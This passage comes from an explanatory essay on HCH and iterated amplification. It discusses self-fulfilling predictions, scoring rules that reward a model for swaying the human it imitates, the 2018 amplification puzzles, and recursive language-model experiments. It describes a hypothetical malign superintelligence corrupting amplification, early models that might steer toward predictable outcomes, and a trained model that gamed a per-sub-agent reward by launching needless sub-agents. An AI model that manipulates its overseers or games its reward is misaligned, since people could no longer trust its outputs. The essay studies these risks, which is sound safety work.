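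An early model's prediction can also change which fixed point training reaches. Suppose Hugh takes a vote among three copies, and unaided Hugh says "yes" 60% of the time. Ordinary training ends at "yes". But if an early model predicts that the answer will be "no", all three copies say "no", Hugh reports "no", and every later model learns "no". Because the prediction matches the training data, training doesn't correct it, even if "yes" was the right answer.

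One could ask the model to predict how training would have gone if no model had looked ahead. That question has one answer, given the starting model and the number of rounds. But training can't teach the model to make this kind of prediction rather than a self-fulfilling one, because both fit the data equally well.

With strict reductions, there is only one fixed point, and early predictions have no lasting effect. Hubinger and his co-authors conclude that when people don't manage strict reductions, the choice of fixed point is "essentially up to how the early predictors make their predictions". The vote among three copies supports this conclusion.

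Their other problem involves a model that predicts a future malign superintelligence pretending to take part in amplification. They warn that one such model could corrupt the whole procedure, because later models trying to predict the outcome would have to predict the superintelligence too. If the reductions were strict and the rounds perfect, the damage would not last, because later rounds would correct the answers one rank at a time.

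But this recovery requires Hugh to keep asking smaller questions whatever he reads, and he might stop after reading a malign reply. It also requires each new model to learn his answers to every question. A real model could match Hugh on all the training questions and still predict the superintelligence's answers on others. The warning is therefore sound for real training, though not for the idealized version.

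### Rewards for being predictable

Hubinger and his co-authors worry that early models might choose the fixed point that makes the resulting world most predictable, which could be highly unsafe. Steiner has a related worry. The copies that answer Hugh's sub-questions are the same model that learns to predict his answer, so training might reward replies that make people react predictably, and so push the copies away from how people normally behave.

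A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, but here it can, because Hugh reads the machine's answers before he writes his own.

If Hugh repeats the machine's reply, every probability x of "yes" is a fixed point, with an expected penalty of x(1 − x). The penalty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at a certain "yes" or a certain "no". A model that settled on the fixed point with the lowest penalty would therefore give a certain answer, but the penalty would not favor the correct one.

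The forecast with the best score may not be a fixed point. Suppose Hugh answers alone 10% of the time, says "yes" in 60% of those cases, and otherwise repeats the machine's reply. His only fixed point is 60%, where the expected penalty is 0.24. If the machine always says "yes", Hugh says "yes" 96% of the time and the expected penalty drops to 0.04. With the logarithmic penalty that developers normally use to train language models, the best forecast is about 99%, and Hugh then says "yes" about 95% of the time.

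Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not one the forecaster would still believe after making it. For questions with two possible outcomes, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, they can design scoring rules whose best forecasts are as close as one likes to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible in general for more than two outcomes. Hugh's answers are usually whole texts, with far more than two possibilities, so changing the scoring rule is unlikely to solve the problem for HCH.

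Whether training rewards influence depends on the method. In ordinary imitation, Hugh has already written his answer when the model trains on it. The model can reduce its penalty only by matching that answer, so each update moves it toward T(p), and it can settle only at a fixed point. Developers reward influence if they run the training several times and keep the model with the lowest error, or if they use reinforcement learning to reward a whole tree for being easy to predict.

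Steiner thought that removing this incentive might require expensive training on clean data, with a high fraction of answers from humans. In the last example, having Hugh answer alone 70% of the time would not be enough, because the best forecast under the squared penalty would be 67.5%, while he would then say "yes" only 62% of the time.

### Five puzzles from 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In place of a human, a short computer program split each question into parts, put them to the model and combined the replies. It could also look up simple facts directly. A second model learned to imitate the program, so the researchers rarely had to run the original.

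| Puzzle | Sub-questions | What shrinks | Uses of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, then do so again | The number of times, for at most four levels | 7,000 |
| Find the value of one of 64 variables, each a constant or a function of two earlier ones | Find the values of the two earlier variables | The position in the list, for at most 56 levels | 6,000 |
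| Add up a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern with gaps | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1 | The number of gaps, for at most five levels | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point, among 64 points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, and ask for the label from there | The distance to the labeled point, if the replies are right | 20,000 |
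| Find the distance between two of 64 points in a network | Find the first point on the route, and ask for the distance from there | The distance, if the replies are right | 24,000 |

The models learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than models trained on the correct answers. Those models needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the program at most 24,000 times. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. Once trained, the model answered directly, without a tree, and the researchers pointed out that it might solve a puzzle quite differently from the program. They also said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

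The shuffle experiment tracked accuracy separately at each depth. The program could square or cube a shuffle without the model's help, so the model learned those answers first and the deeper ones later. Accuracy fell a little at each level because the model was always less accurate than the combination of program and model that it imitated, and because that combination needed several correct replies to get a deeper question right. Real rounds of training therefore don't add levels as cleanly as perfect rounds would.

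The last puzzle breaks the rule that questions must shrink. To find the first point on the route from x to y, the program begins by asking the model that same question. It then gets a second candidate by either asking again or picking a random neighbor of x, each with probability 1/2. If both candidates are neighbors of x, it returns the one with the shorter route. If people followed these instructions literally, the tree would never end, and the least fixed point would be "no reply".

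The model learned the puzzle anyway, and the fixed-point equation suggests why. Suppose x has two neighbors, one right and one wrong, and the replies about distance are correct. If the model names the wrong neighbor with probability q, the program returns it only when both candidates are wrong, which happens with probability

q × (q/2 + 1/4).

For q from 0 to 1, q equals this probability only when q = 0, so the wrong answer can't persist. Without the random neighbor, the probability would be q², and a model that always named the wrong neighbor would keep doing so. A little independent work at each level was enough to leave only the good solution.

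### Language models that call themselves

More recent experiments use language models that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. These are analogies to HCH rather than tests of it, because the models don't imitate a particular person and most of them don't train on the output of their own trees. The experiments' scores measure whether an answer is correct, not whether a person would endorse it after reflection. But they still show how extra depth affects a system whose members make mistakes.

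In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested two models with depth limits from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model can write and run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls too. GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini, so its trees did not consist of identical copies. The table gives the scores in percent.

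| Test | Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Classifying and counting the entries in a long text | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
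| | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| The same for pairs of entries | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained most from depth on the pairs test, which requires the most work for a given length of text. That test has only 20 questions, so small differences between depths mean little. Qwen3-Coder got steadily worse with depth on the code questions. The researchers attributed this to its frequent syntax errors, which spread through the tree when the models it called made them too, much as mistakes did with the ledgers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

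Other results are also mixed. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a second level of calls lowered DeepSeek v3.2's score on the counting test by about eight points, to 33.7%. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60% with one level and 55% with two. DeepSeek found the answers without recursion but scored 0% because it wrapped them in long explanations, so its improvement with one level is weak evidence that recursion helped it reason.

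In *DAR* (2026), which tested models on applying rules to cases, a recursive setup lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on an airline task from 86.3% to 12.5%. On a yes-or-no task, the same setup barely changed GPT-5.1's accuracy and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 59.1% to 69.7%.

Most of these models had no training in delegation. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) came closer to amplification in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. They trained a single model to work at every level of the tree, though with rewards instead of imitation. One test was a crafting game in which making an item may require making other items first. The model trained on tasks with four to six layers of ingredients and a depth limit of 6. On tasks with seven to nine layers and a limit of 12, it succeeded 88% of the time, against 20% for a model that worked alone. Its successful trees were deeper for harder tasks. On long documents,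 nearly all the successful trees had only one level of calls, because splitting the text once was enough.

In the same experiments, one scoring rule caused runaway recursion. When the researchers added a reward for each sub-agent that succeeded, the model launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success on the main task collapsed after about 40 training steps. Rewarding the share of sub-agents that succeeded, instead of the number, prevented this.

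Runaway calls can also occur without such a reward. Zhang and colleagues had to instruct Qwen3-Coder not to make too many calls, because otherwise it made thousands for basic tasks.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe another danger, in which an agent hands its whole task to a copy, which hands it to another copy, and so on. In their company's software, a sub-agent must state which work it is delegating and which it is keeping, and the software rejects the request if it keeps nothing. They claim this guarantees that delegation ends even without a depth limit, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

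Requiring Hugh to keep some of the work doesn't make the task he delegates smaller. He could ask the machine his own question and keep only the job of checking the reply for spelling mistakes. If every copy did the same, each would have work left to do, but the chain would never end. The rule would guarantee termination only if the software also checked that each delegated task was smaller than the one before it.

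The trees in these experiments usually end on their own. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) covers 14,148 runs of a system without a fixed depth limit. The runs reached a maximum depth of 2.9 levels on average. Only 12 went deeper than 10 levels, and they all finished. The paper still recommends a limit of about 10 for real use, because it would affect fewer than one run in a thousand and prevent endless runs.

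A limit like that would have stopped one successful run in *Harness as a Language* (2026). An agent had passed its work to a new copy of itself 69 times in a row when it reached a question about lectures it had seen earlier. Each copy received the full history as a variable it could search, much like Hugh's pointers, and the last one found the relevant lectures and answered correctly. The run shows that a chain of 70 copies can keep information intact when no copy has to rewrite it, though one success doesn't show how reliable such chains are.
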